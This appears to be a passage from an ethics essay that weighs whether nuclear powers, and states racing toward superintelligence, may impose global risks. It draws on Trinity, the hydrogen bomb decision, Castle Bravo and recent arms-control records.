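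In later work with Nicholas Wheeler, Walker treated strong internal government as a condition of responsible ownership. Other scholars object that Western writers have long assumed that poorer countries are less reasonable. Kenneth Waltz dismissed the distinction between more and less responsible owners as "wild rhetoric" because he thought nuclear weapons make any state careful. Waltz seems too confident, since a government that has lost control of its army may also lose control of its warheads. The test of strong internal government would be fairer if every owner had to pass it, including those that consider themselves reasonable.

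### The case against any possession

Many states have stopped waiting for the owners of nuclear weapons to disarm. After three international conferences on what a nuclear explosion would do to people, 122 states voted in July 2017 to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. According to the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, the treaty forbids its members, among other things, to make, test, possess, use or threaten to use the weapons, or to let another state station them on their territory.

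Supporters of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) deny that anyone can own nuclear weapons responsibly. At a meeting in March 2025, they declared that deterrence depends on a nuclear risk that threatens everyone's survival, as MeteoWeb's *La riunione del TPNW respinge le armi* (2025) reported. They added that the weapons endanger all states, whether those states own them, rely on them or firmly oppose them. A Peruvian or a Kenyan could make a similar complaint about a race to superintelligence.

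The United States, Britain and France had boycotted the negotiations. In a joint statement after the vote, they explained the boycott by citing a "common responsibility to protect and strengthen our collective security system", which they said the ban would undermine. This comes much closer to the permission argument than most official statements about AI do. But the three governments did not explain why their responsibility for security entitled them to keep everyone else at risk.

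Claiming a common responsibility is also awkward when most of the states that supposedly share it object. The 122 states that voted for the treaty were nearly two-thirds of the UN's members, though voting for a treaty commits a state to less than joining it does. The treaty had 75 parties when its first review conference opened in November 2026, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026), and none of them was nuclear-armed. The votes show that the owners lack general consent to keep the weapons indefinitely, but not that abolishing them quickly would be safe.

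Other objections concern the threat itself. The theologian Paul Ramsey compared deterrence to tying babies to car bumpers to make people drive more carefully. The philosopher Steven Lee called it a form of hostage-holding, because it threatens innocent people to control their leaders. Nye replies that most people today do not live in the fear that Ramsey's babies would feel. Considine and Souter also note that, unlike ordinary hostages, the people under threat can go on with their lives.

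Considine and Souter also draw an objection from republicanism, a theory of freedom that the philosopher Philip Pettit did much to develop. This objection doesn't depend on fear or interference. Republicans hold that a slave whose kind master never interferes with her is still not free, because he could interfere whenever he liked. They call this domination, or subjection to somebody else's unchecked power. Considine and Souter argue that nuclear weapons put the world's population in a similar position, even if no state ever uses them.

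The political scientist Daniel Deudney gives three reasons to think the power to use nuclear weapons is unchecked: a leader may have to decide very fast, one person often makes the decision, and the people it affects have no say at the time. Cutting the risk of nuclear war tenfold would make a woman in Peru safer, but a president in Washington or Moscow could still kill her without ever answering to her.

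The objection may apply too widely, because a great power could also ruin a small country with ordinary bombs or a blockade. Republicans could reply that this is domination too, and that nuclear weapons extend it to everyone at once. It is harder to say what a single owner should do, because if Britain disarmed tomorrow, eight states would still have the same power. Until they all disarm, the objection supports checks on the owners, such as inspections, treaty limits that a new leader cannot quietly drop, and rules that stop any one person from ordering a launch alone.

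### The record in 2026

Owners that wanted to show good faith could point to little progress over the year. The estimated total fell from 12,241 warheads to 12,187, but it includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. Kristensen and Korda put the number in military stockpiles, which states could use, at about 9,745, roughly 130 more than the year before. An owner can cite the fall in the total as evidence of disarmament, but the stockpile figure is a better measure of the danger. *World nuclear forces* (2026), a summary from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which publishes these estimates, adds that states keep some 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on high alert.

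The total number of warheads is still falling but may soon start to rise. The institute expects this reversal because states are dismantling old warheads more slowly and deploying new ones faster, as AFP's *World facing increased nuclear risk, researchers warn* reported.

Russia has 5,420 warheads and the United States 5,042, together about 86 per cent of the world's total, according to news.at's *Nuklearwaffenbestände nehmen laut SIPRI-Bericht weltweit zu* (2026). New START, the treaty that limited their strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The president of the UN General Assembly said this left those arsenals without binding limits for the first time since 1972.

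In May 2026 the conference that reviews the NPT failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) describes four weeks of talks among 130 states. The United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station, and in 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on the Middle East.

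Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that each of the three conferences broke down over a single regional issue. These breakdowns are weak evidence that the owners have abandoned Article VI, since two governments can disagree about Iran and still negotiate honestly about warheads. The loss of New START is more serious. During the conference, negotiators removed a direct call on Washington and Moscow to start talks on a replacement, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Neither government can claim to be carrying out its duty under Article VI while no such talks are taking place, though their absence does not show which of the two is more to blame.

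### When maintaining an arsenal creates a new danger

All nine owners continued to modernise their arsenals in 2025, and most deployed new weapon systems. Governments often describe this as maintenance, which is sometimes accurate, but they use the word for everything from a better lock to a new kind of missile.

The baseline test helps to tell these apart. Nye mentions the special locks that gave states better control over their warheads. Such locks reduce the danger from weapons that already exist, and hardly anyone abroad would object to them. But an extra hundred warheads are a new danger, even if the government builds them to deter a rival.

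Greater accuracy has made it possible to use smaller warheads, which might kill fewer civilians. But as Nye warns, they may also make nuclear weapons seem normal and usable, while the danger of escalation remains. Supporters often argue that smaller warheads deter better because a leader might really use them, so they can't dismiss the higher chance of use as a minor concern.

A state can create a new danger without building anything. Nye writes that a bomb in the basement is less risky than bombs on the front line. According to AFP, nuclear-armed states have been taking weapons out of storage and putting them on delivery systems. This doesn't change the number of warheads, but it makes a false alarm more dangerous. Changes to command systems also need care. VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference* reported that delegates at the prohibition treaty's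 review conference raised the risks of using artificial intelligence in nuclear command. Such software would probably make people safer if it only caught false alarms, but it could make them less safe if it left a leader less time to think.

The hardest case is an exact replacement. Suppose a submarine will wear out in 2040, and a new one with the same missiles would serve until 2080. The old submarine is an existing danger, but the danger after 2040 is new because it will arise only if the government builds the replacement. Crews and technicians already sustain the threat from today's weapons, in Foot's sense of keeping a harmful sequence going, and ordering the new submarine would extend that threat by forty years.

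Building the new submarine may still be justified. Rivals may have their own weapons in 2040, and retiring the old submarine without replacing it could amount to one-sided disarmament. But the government has to base this argument on what it expects the world to be like in 2040. It can't just say that it inherited the old submarine, because it has years in which to avoid needing another. It could order fewer, extend the old one's life while it negotiates, or offer to cancel the new one if a rival cancels something similar. If it orders the full fleet without trying any of these, its claim to be only managing an inherited danger becomes hard to believe.

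### What the permission covers

A state that owns nuclear weapons may keep some of them for a time, provided that giving them up faster would put people in greater danger, including people outside its alliances. This permission comes from the difficulty of disarming safely and has little to do with being a great power. North Korea could rely on it too, if disarming overnight would start a war that disarming more slowly would avoid.

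Great powers have heavier duties. The United States and Russia have most of the warheads, so they can do most to lower the risk. Along with the other three recognised nuclear-weapon states, they also accepted a duty to negotiate disarmament in return for other states not acquiring nuclear weapons. These powers have to keep reducing the chance of war, negotiate seriously, accept outside checks, and justify each new or replacement system as they would any other new danger.

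An owner that neglects these duties does not have to disarm overnight, because its neglect does not make a hasty exit any safer. It is like the pilot over the city if she could have landed an hour ago. She may fly only as far as the nearest runway, and she is already wronging the people below by still being in the air.

States without nuclear weapons cannot use this permission to acquire them, since they can avoid the danger by not building any. Waltz thought that nuclear weapons would make regional rivals more careful, as he believed they had made the great powers. Some people now draw a similar lesson from Ukraine, which gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory in return for promises that Russia later broke. Nye answers that Ukraine could not have used those weapons as they were, and that trying to convert them might have brought a Russian attack sooner. A state close to having a bomb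 passes through what he calls a "valley of vulnerability", in which its neighbours have a reason to strike before it finishes.

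## The first atomic test, the hydrogen bomb and the Pacific tests

The United States chose to create a new danger in July 1945, when nobody had yet exploded an atomic bomb, and again in January 1950, when nobody had built a hydrogen bomb. It could not argue either time, as a state that already owns nuclear weapons can, that giving them up quickly would be dangerous. In 1954 it tested hydrogen bombs on islands it was supposed to be looking after for the people who lived there.

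It is fairer to judge the decisions to test the first atomic bomb and develop the hydrogen bomb by what people knew at the time than by how they turned out. A driver who shuts his eyes on the motorway is reckless even if he gets home safely. Similarly, these decisions could have been reckless even though the atmosphere did not catch fire in 1945 and no state has used a hydrogen bomb in war.

### Would the air burn?

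At a small meeting of physicists in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller asked what would happen to the air if an atomic bomb exploded in it. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. If the bomb made the air hot enough, each fusion might heat the air around it and cause more, until the whole atmosphere burned. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the Los Alamos laboratory, travelled to Michigan to warn his superior, Arthur Compton.

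Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, checked the idea and found it "just incredibly unlikely", as he told Horgan in 1991 (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*). Teller then had the physicist Emil Konopinski study it more thoroughly. Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller eventually set out the argument in a classified report.

A fire keeps burning only if it produces heat faster than it loses it, so they compared the two rates for nitrogen. Because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, they assumed, very pessimistically, that any two nuclei that touched would react and that each reaction would release as much energy as the most productive one. Heat is lost when hot electrons give off X-rays, which carry energy away because air is transparent to them.

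The losses were greater than the gains at every temperature they considered. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, was large at lower temperatures but fell to about 1.6 at the highest, around a hundred billion degrees.

A factor of 1.6 would be a thin margin for the whole planet, but no bomb could get the air nearly that hot. Bethe (1946) estimated that the air around an exploding atomic bomb reaches only about a million degrees, partly because the casing and other inert parts absorb much of the heat. The hot region would also have to be large, or its energy would escape before the reaction could spread. By the report's figures, heating enough air to the dangerous temperature would require completely fissioning well over a thousand tonnes of material. The bomb in the first test, Trinity, contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

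The three physicists concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but added that "the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations makes further work on the subject highly desirable". They also warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might be catastrophic for the whole world, because of the shock and the radioactive contamination.

Häggström treats Trinity as the one striking precedent for AI companies that risk everyone's lives, and he says the test went ahead despite the report's caveat. But Wiescher and Langanke (2024) point out in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that the report dates from 1946, the year after the test. Bethe remembered the calculations as settling the matter before Trinity, and the laboratory's official history of 1947 also says that they ruled out ignition.

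Häggström's underlying point still holds after the correction, because the measurements were also missing in 1945. Wiescher and Langanke write that without them, ignition "could not be deemed impossible". In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge measured the reaction with an accelerator built for the purpose and found that nitrogen fuses less readily than assumed in the report.

Waiting for those measurements would have delayed the test by years. The delay would have been worthwhile if the safety of the atmosphere had depended on an optimistic guess about nitrogen, but the physicists had made a pessimistic one. Bethe also had an argument that did not depend on their calculation. The elements in air and water are abundant in stars, at far higher temperatures than a bomb could produce in the air, and they do not explode there. He admitted that physicists knew the temperatures inside stars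 only through theory.

They could still have made a mistake. Bethe told Horgan that in 1942 the same group thought an atomic bomb might easily ignite liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, but later found that this was very difficult. Soon after the war, according to Time, he told a Senate committee that igniting the air was "extremely unlikely". In 1976 he wrote that it was "simply impossible", but "extremely unlikely" better describes what he could have known in 1945.

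### The story of three in a million

Compton is often said to have set a limit on the risk in advance. The story comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less.

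If this were true, it would be a rare case of someone deciding what risk of extinction was acceptable before taking it. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. That limit is several thousand times stricter than the 2 per cent risk that Aaronson said he might accept from AI.

The evidence for Compton's limit is poor. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* points out that many of Compton's remarks in the interview match his 1956 memoir almost word for word, and questions how much of the interview took place. The memoir gave no number. In it, Compton wrote that nobody should make the bombs unless the calculations reliably showed that they could not explode the air or the sea. Bethe thought that Buck had misunderstood Compton. Later writers have also garbled the figure. An addendum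 to Horgan's interview gives it as one in three million, a ninth of the original three in a million.

It is also unclear how the physicists could have arrived at such a figure. They compared energy gained with energy lost and concluded that the air would not burn. A probability could only have described the chance that their physics was wrong, and there is no record that anyone tried to estimate that.

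Compton wrote in his memoir that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity, a remark that bears on present arguments about AI. He worked on the bomb because he feared a Nazi victory, but he did not think this fear could justify a serious risk of extinction.

### Who was at risk from Trinity

If the physicists had been wrong in concluding that the test would not ignite the atmosphere, everyone on earth would have died. The scientists who checked this danger all worked for the people who wanted the bomb. Nobody outside the project knew enough to object, and most members of Congress did not know it existed.

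The original justification had also lapsed. The Manhattan Project began as a race with Nazi Germany, and people who feared that Hitler would hold the world hostage had a strong reason to hurry. But as Bunk's *How do you end up nervously joking about maybe ending the world?* points out, Germany surrendered in May, two months before the test. The remaining reasons were the war against Japan and the Potsdam conference, since Harry Truman wanted to know whether he had a working bomb before he negotiated with Stalin there. These were serious reasons, but neither involved a rival about to get the bomb first.

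The people of New Mexico faced a more ordinary danger, radioactive fallout. The planners expected it and had soldiers ready to evacuate people, but they did not warn those living nearby because they wanted to keep the test secret. In the end they evacuated nobody. Tucker and Alvarez (2019), in *Trinity*, report that infant mortality was unusually high in the counties downwind, and that officials ignored the evidence for some seventy years. County death rates cannot show which deaths the fallout caused, and the people who might have explained the deaths at the time did not investigate them.

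The scientists took the smaller risk, of burning the atmosphere, very seriously, while the army took too little care over a danger it fully expected. The army could have moved a few families out of the way, even though it could not have asked the whole world for permission during a secret wartime project.

### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy nuclei. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to heat light nuclei until they fuse, and its designers can make it more powerful by adding more fuel. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, Teller and others urged the American government to build this "super" as fast as possible.

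The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American programme, asked its scientific advisers about the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, met for two days in October. It judged that a concerted national effort had a better than even chance of producing a working weapon within five years, but none of the eight members present would endorse that effort.

They supported other atomic weapons, and the same report recommended more work on tactical ones and studies of how to produce more bomb material. They objected to the super because its power had no limit except the difficulty of delivering it, and they thought any use of it would kill enormous numbers of civilians. They also worried that the radioactivity from a few very large bombs might affect the whole world.

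Six members wrote that the dangers to mankind "wholly outweigh any military advantage". They answered the objection that the Soviet Union might build the weapon anyway by arguing that an American super would not stop it. If the Soviet Union used one, they added, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs.

In a separate opinion, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the hydrogen bomb "a danger to humanity as a whole". They wanted the president to tell the world that starting to develop it would be wrong, and to invite other nations to promise not to build it. They thought the United States would probably detect a test by anyone who broke the promise, even without inspectors.

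The two groups disagreed about what the United States should do if the Soviet government refused. The six said that nobody should ever produce the weapon, but they also wrote of keeping its feasibility unproven "until the present climate of world opinion changes". Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reported that Oppenheimer, at his 1954 security hearing, denied that they had meant to oppose it forever, and the quoted words give his account some support.

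### Truman's responsibility

On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control of atomic energy. He explained in the *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman Library, 1950) that it was "part of my responsibility as Commander in Chief" to see that the country could defend itself against any aggressor.

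The responsibility Truman cited was to Americans, and it does not explain why people elsewhere should live with the danger. Others claimed that the hydrogen bomb would protect everyone. Senator Tom Connally, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, said it would help keep peace in the world as the atomic bomb had, according to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advised that publicly renouncing the weapon would endanger world peace as well as American security. Combined with Truman's statement, these claims come close to arguing that a responsibility for international order permits creating new global risks, but Truman did not make that argument himself.

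Truman also said that the commission would "continue" its work, which made the decision sound smaller than it was. Scientists had done theoretical work on the super since 1942, but it had never had a high priority and had not produced a weapon. By the persistence test, the American hydrogen bomb was a new danger, because it would not exist unless Americans built it.

Hardly anyone the hydrogen bomb would endanger had a say in the decision to build it. The advisory committee consulted diplomats, generals and intelligence officials, all of them American. Like the committee, three of the five commissioners opposed a crash programme. The *New York Times* published a long article about the weapon in January, but the public had little time to discuss it. *The H-Bomb Crisis* (1950), a Federation of American Scientists newsletter that set out the range of opinion, appeared two weeks after the decision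 was announced.

Truman complained of being "blitzed into the thing by the military establishment", though he seems to have had little doubt about the outcome. By one account of the final meeting, he asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb. When his advisers said they could, he replied that there was no choice. But the scientists had already considered this possibility, and the harder question was whether an American hydrogen bomb would make anybody safer if the Russians had one too.

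### Would Stalin have stopped?

In 1952, a State Department panel on disarmament, chaired by Oppenheimer and including the engineer Vannevar Bush, proposed postponing the first full test of a hydrogen bomb. The test was due days before a presidential election, and the panel wanted to leave the decision to the next president. It also thought that an agreement not to test would be unusually easy to check because the explosions were so large. Once the United States had tested, the Soviet Union would be much less likely to accept such an agreement, and it might learn something from the debris.

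The government refused. On 1 November the bomb, called Mike, destroyed the Pacific island of Elugelab. Mike was about seven hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb that used some fusion in August 1953, and a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet weapons who later became a dissident, thought that American restraint would have achieved nothing. Stalin and his circle already understood what the weapon could do. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that they would have seen an American pause as a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have pressed ahead.

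He is a very good witness because he had joined the Soviet effort in 1948, before Truman's decision, and so knew that the Soviet programme was not simply a response to the American one. His judgement makes it hard to believe that Stalin would have honoured the pledge Fermi and Rabi proposed.

It is less damaging to the argument about atomic retaliation, which never relied on Stalin's restraint. Two weeks after Mike, the United States tested an ordinary fission bomb of about 500 kilotons, more than thirty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. A country with many such weapons could have destroyed any Soviet city in reply to a Soviet hydrogen bomb. A defender of Truman could say that Soviet leaders might still have bullied America's allies if they alone had the larger weapon. That would have done real harm, but more to prestige and nerve than to survival.

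Sakharov's judgement also applies less to the 1952 proposal than to the 1949 one, because Stalin died in March 1953, four months after the Mike test. Nobody offered his successors a test ban before either side had a finished weapon, so nobody knows whether they would have agreed to one.

Truman had reason to continue some research in January 1950, because he could not rule out a Soviet hydrogen bomb and had a duty to prepare for one. But before ordering the work to go ahead, he could have made the offer that Fermi and Rabi suggested. If Stalin had refused, the United States would have lost a few months but could have shown other countries that it had tried. The same is true of 1952, when postponing the test would have been less of a setback because the device was nearly ready and the scientists could have kept it.

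### Castle Bravo

Castle Bravo, conducted at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954, was the United States' first test of a hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could carry. A caption in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' reprint of an article by Bethe (1950) gives an expected yield of six megatons and an actual yield of 15. The Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation* gives a predicted yield of four to six megatons, so the bomb was at least two and a half times as powerful as expected.

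The fuel contained two kinds of lithium. The designers expected lithium-6 to produce the tritium that feeds the fusion, and they treated the heavier, more common lithium-7 as almost inert. They had overlooked that the very fast neutrons inside the bomb would also split lithium-7, which produced a great deal of extra tritium.

This was the kind of mistake that would have mattered most in 1945. The physicists who studied the atmosphere could make pessimistic assumptions about the reactions they knew of, but not about one they had not thought of. They could also check their conclusions against the evidence of the stars, while the designers of Bravo had no such check. Bethe had written in 1946 that every improved bomb would need its own detailed study before a test, advice that was meant for the atmosphere but was also good for fallout.

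The explosion sucked up coral from the reef and scattered it downwind as radioactive ash. The ash fell on about 240 Marshallese on Rongelap, Ailinginae and Utirik atolls, and on 28 American servicemen at a weather station. On Rongelap, about a hundred miles away, children played in it. Many people there vomited and later developed burns and lost their hair. The military evacuated the Americans first and reached Rongelap about two days after the explosion. In the following decades, most of the Rongelap people who were small children in 1954 developed thyroid disease.

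The ash also fell on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat outside the danger zone that the United States had announced. All 23 men on board became ill, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September.

Ignorance about lithium-7 excuses part of this, but not leaving people on Rongelap, because a bomb of the expected size could also have sent dangerous fallout there. The navy had moved the people of Rongelap as a precaution before the much smaller tests of 1946, but it left them at home in 1954. The commanders went ahead even though weather officers had reported, a few hours before the explosion, that the winds had become less favourable and that some were blowing towards Rongelap.

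Some earlier studies covered harm to a narrower group of people. Reines, in *Spread of Radioactive Contamination from a Tower-Burst Atomic Bomb*, examined for Los Alamos whether tests were feasible, given their possible effect on "American lives, well-being, and property". That criterion could favor testing the largest bombs in the Marshall Islands, because it left out harm to the Marshallese.

### What the islanders agreed to

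The United States had, at least nominally, asked some of the islanders for their consent. In February 1946 the American military governor, Commodore Ben Wyatt, met the 167 people of Bikini after church. He asked them to leave for a while so that his government could test bombs for the good of mankind and to end all world wars, and they agreed.

This consent was weak because the islanders had just passed from Japanese military rule to American, Wyatt's superiors had already chosen the site, and nobody could tell them when they could return. Within two years, many were close to starving on the atoll where the navy had put them. The people of Bikini also could not consent for the people of Rongelap, who were still at home when the ash fell on them.

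In 1947 the islands became part of a United Nations trust territory, which the United States was to govern on behalf of the inhabitants until they could govern themselves. It was the only "strategic" trust, meaning that the Security Council supervised it and the United States could use it for defence. The trusteeship agreement let the United States build bases and close areas for security reasons, but also obliged it to protect the inhabitants' health and guard them against the loss of their lands and resources.

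In this case, other states had actually given a great power a special responsibility, which included helping to keep international peace. If a duty to keep order could ever permit a state to endanger outsiders, it should have done so here. Yet the same agreement required the trustee to keep these particular outsiders safe. The trustee was like Thomson's mayor, who may not send a trolley towards people who came to lunch on his promise that they would be safe.

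In April 1954 a group of Marshallese petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests at once. If the tests were absolutely necessary for the well-being of everyone in the world, they added, the United States should take every possible precaution, including moving people to safety first and paying for what they lost. This was a generous reply to Wyatt's argument, since the petitioners granted that the good of mankind might require something of them, though they asked somebody to show that it did. The Trusteeship Council recommended precautions but did not call for an end to the tests. The United States kept testing there until 1958, bringing the total to 67 explosions.

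### The argument in the Yale Law Journal

In 1955 the *Yale Law Journal* published two articles about whether the tests were legal. Emanuel Margolis, an American lawyer, argued in *The Hydrogen Bomb Experiments and International Law* that they were illegal. He reasoned that the high seas belong to no state and every country may sail and fish there. By warning ships away from a vast area and contaminating fish outside it, the United States had interfered with other people's equal right to use the ocean. Margolis also thought that the tests broke the trusteeship agreement, because they poisoned islands where the United States was supposed to protect the inhabitants' health and land.

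Myres McDougal, a Yale law professor, and Norbert Schlei replied in *The Hydrogen Bomb Tests in Perspective*, which called the tests "lawful measures for security". They thought Margolis had turned the freedom of the seas into an absolute rule that no state had ever followed. Navies had long closed parts of the ocean for gunnery practice, and coastal states stopped ships beyond their own waters to catch smugglers. In their view, states make such claims, other states accept or resist them, and the reasonable ones survive. Judging a claim therefore required weighing what it protected against the burden it placed on other users of the sea.

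McDougal and Schlei thought the United States did well by that standard. It closed the area only temporarily, in a part of the Pacific with little shipping, and it offered compensation for harm. They weighed the burden on others against the security of the free world, which they thought depended on American weapons as long as no effective international body controlled them. They interpreted the trusteeship in the same way, since its purposes included international peace and security and the Security Council had known that it was giving the islands to a nuclear power for strategic use.

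McDougal and Schlei were probably right to reject an absolute rule against closing parts of the sea. Such a rule would have forbidden many harmless naval exercises, and a short closure of empty water is easy to justify. Their argument is also one of the clearest attempts to justify a dangerous project by a responsibility for order, because they appealed to a benefit that other countries were supposed to share as well as to American interests.

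It is much weaker on the trusteeship. A reasonableness test works tolerably well between states that can object, as Japan could by protesting about its fishermen. The Marshallese had no government of their own to protest for them, and the United States, which should have spoken for them, was setting off the bombs. The trusteeship agreement let the United States build bases and close areas but did not mention nuclear tests. Judge Hackworth wanted to limit implied powers to those necessary for using the powers that states had granted. Under that test, the United States would have had to explain why, as trustee, it needed to explode hydrogen bombs upwind of the people in its care.

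The comparison of benefits and harms also left out the safer option of delaying the test. Even if McDougal and Schlei were right that the free world needed to test the bomb, it did not need to do so that morning, in that wind, with families still on Rongelap. A delay of a few days would not have endangered the free world's security. Someone who defends a risky project by its very large benefit has to show that the benefit required each of the risks, and at Bravo it plainly did not.

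### The test ban and the bill

The Bravo test made fallout an international political issue. In Japan tens of millions of people signed petitions against nuclear weapons, and Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, called for a halt to testing in April 1954. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It also banned underground tests that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing state's borders.

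The treaty came too late to prevent the hydrogen bomb, and underground tests let both sides keep improving their weapons. France and China did not sign, and China went on testing in the atmosphere until 1980. Still, the ban supports part of what Fermi and Rabi had said, because the three governments relied on their own instruments to detect cheating rather than on international inspectors. They could do this because a large explosion in the open air is difficult to hide. The treaty is weaker evidence that Stalin would have accepted a ban in 1950, since by 1963 the Soviet Union had the hydrogen bomb and had recently come close to nuclear war over Cuba.

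The United States paid Japan two million dollars in January 1955 for the harm to the fishermen and the fishing industry, but denied legal liability. It did not compensate the people of Rongelap until 1964, when Congress voted them 950,000 dollars. In 1986, as the Marshall Islands became self-governing, its government and the United States agreed on a 150-million-dollar fund to settle all claims from the tests. A tribunal set up under the agreement later awarded more than two billion dollars, but the fund ran out with most of that unpaid. The United States maintains that the settlement was final.

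McDougal and Schlei counted compensation among the things that made the tests reasonable. If the security of the free world was worth as much as they said, the free world could have afforded to pay full compensation.

A 1990 law compensated people who fell ill after living downwind of the Nevada test site, but it left out those who had lived near Trinity, the first atomic test. Congress included them in July 2025, eighty years after the test.

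## Is a race to transformative AI necessary to keep order?

People who want the United States to race China to superintelligence argue, much as Truman did about the hydrogen bomb, that if a rival can build it, there is no choice but to build it too. They are defending premise 3 of the permission argument, that the dangerous project is necessary for order. To establish this, they have to show not just that winning would be useful, but that the world would be in more danger if the United States held back and that nothing safer would protect the world equally well.

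*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines a state as racing when its main aim in frontier AI is to reach AGI before anyone else. Such a state avoids anything that would slow its own work and tries to slow its rivals' work. A government that builds AI tools for its hospitals is not racing in this sense, so a good reason to develop AI is not automatically a reason to race.

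### The case for racing

The case for racing rests on four claims, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out before criticising them: AGI can be built soon; whoever controls it first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else; it matters a great deal who that is; and some other state is already racing or soon will be. If all four claims are true, a state that holds back only lets someone else get AGI first.

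If the rival is a dictatorship that tests its systems carelessly, a more careful state that stood aside would leave other countries exposed to a more dangerous system. If that system worked, they might have to live under the dictatorship's control, perhaps permanently. People outside the great powers, such as Kenyans and Peruvians, have good reason to fear both outcomes, so the argument for racing can appeal to their interests too.

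Defenders of racing add, as Aschenbrenner did, that a state with a two-year lead can spend one of those years on safety work and still finish first. Safety researchers may also learn more from capable models than from weak ones, and the models may eventually do some of the research themselves. If so, slowing AI down would also slow safety work. Delay also means that people will die of diseases that an earlier AI could have cured.

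The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when no government knows how far its rivals have got. Because a government can't assess a rival's software as easily as it can count missiles, it may assume the worst, build up its own forces, and even decide to strike before the rival gets stronger. Kreps compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when Washington and Moscow understood little about each other's intentions and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

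Faster development would shorten the uncertain period. Kreps also expects AGI to help prevent wars by forecasting how a rival would interpret a blockade or how sanctions would affect its economy. Each government could run such simulations on its own system, using shared methods.

This is a serious argument, but it supports openness better than it supports speed. Kreps assumes that governments can follow one another's progress through published tests and signs of how much computing power each developer uses. A state racing for a decisive advantage has a strong reason to hide that information. Kreps also rejects the idea of AGI as a secret weapon for whoever gets there first. She assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which leaves a long period of uncertainty to shorten. If it is only a few years away, as many people now expect, hurrying would remove much less uncertainty and leave very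 little time for safety work.

Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that the speed itself is the danger. He says AI companies now report outside testing lasting a few days to a few weeks, whereas two years earlier they sometimes held back a finished model for many months. He attributes part of this change to better procedures but blames competition for some of it. He adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all state in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if their competitors do.

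### How a race could defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the racers' main assumptions and argue that a race would be disastrous if those assumptions were true. For superintelligence to give its first owner a decisive military advantage, it would have to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent, because the United States cannot dictate terms to a country that can still destroy American cities. The advantage would also have to arrive suddenly, because a gradual one would give the rival time to catch up or interfere.

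A nuclear-armed rival that understood this would see the project as a threat to its survival, and might attack the data centres before the work was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this danger. The rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, so nobody would need to race against it. The state might keep its project secret, but that would be very hard because the project would need enormous buildings and enough electricity for a city. Or the rival might hold off because it thought it could still win, but then the race would be so close that anyone who stopped for safety would risk losing.

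This is a good reply to Aschenbrenner, because a lead long enough to leave time for safety work is also long enough to frighten the rival. Spying makes the problem worse, since the lead disappears if the rival can steal the system, and the rival has more reason to attack if it can't.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a race would lead to an attack. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power to stop what looks like harmless research, especially while leaders still think of superintelligence as science fiction. But they think a government might take that risk if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. They also worry about Taiwan, which China already claims and where a large share of the world's advanced chips are made.

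The second danger is losing control of the system. A system able to defeat every army in the world would be the worst one to lose control of, and the sudden leap in ability needed for a decisive advantage would leave its makers the least time to learn how to control it. Katzke and Futerman do not say how likely a loss of control is. They claim only that it is more likely if the racers are right that the system would give them a decisive advantage.

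The third danger is that an American victory could end American democracy. The few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, and they would have built it in a hurry and in secret, with little outside supervision. Someone in Peru who is asked to accept a risk so that a democracy wins has reason to ask whether the winner would remain a democracy.

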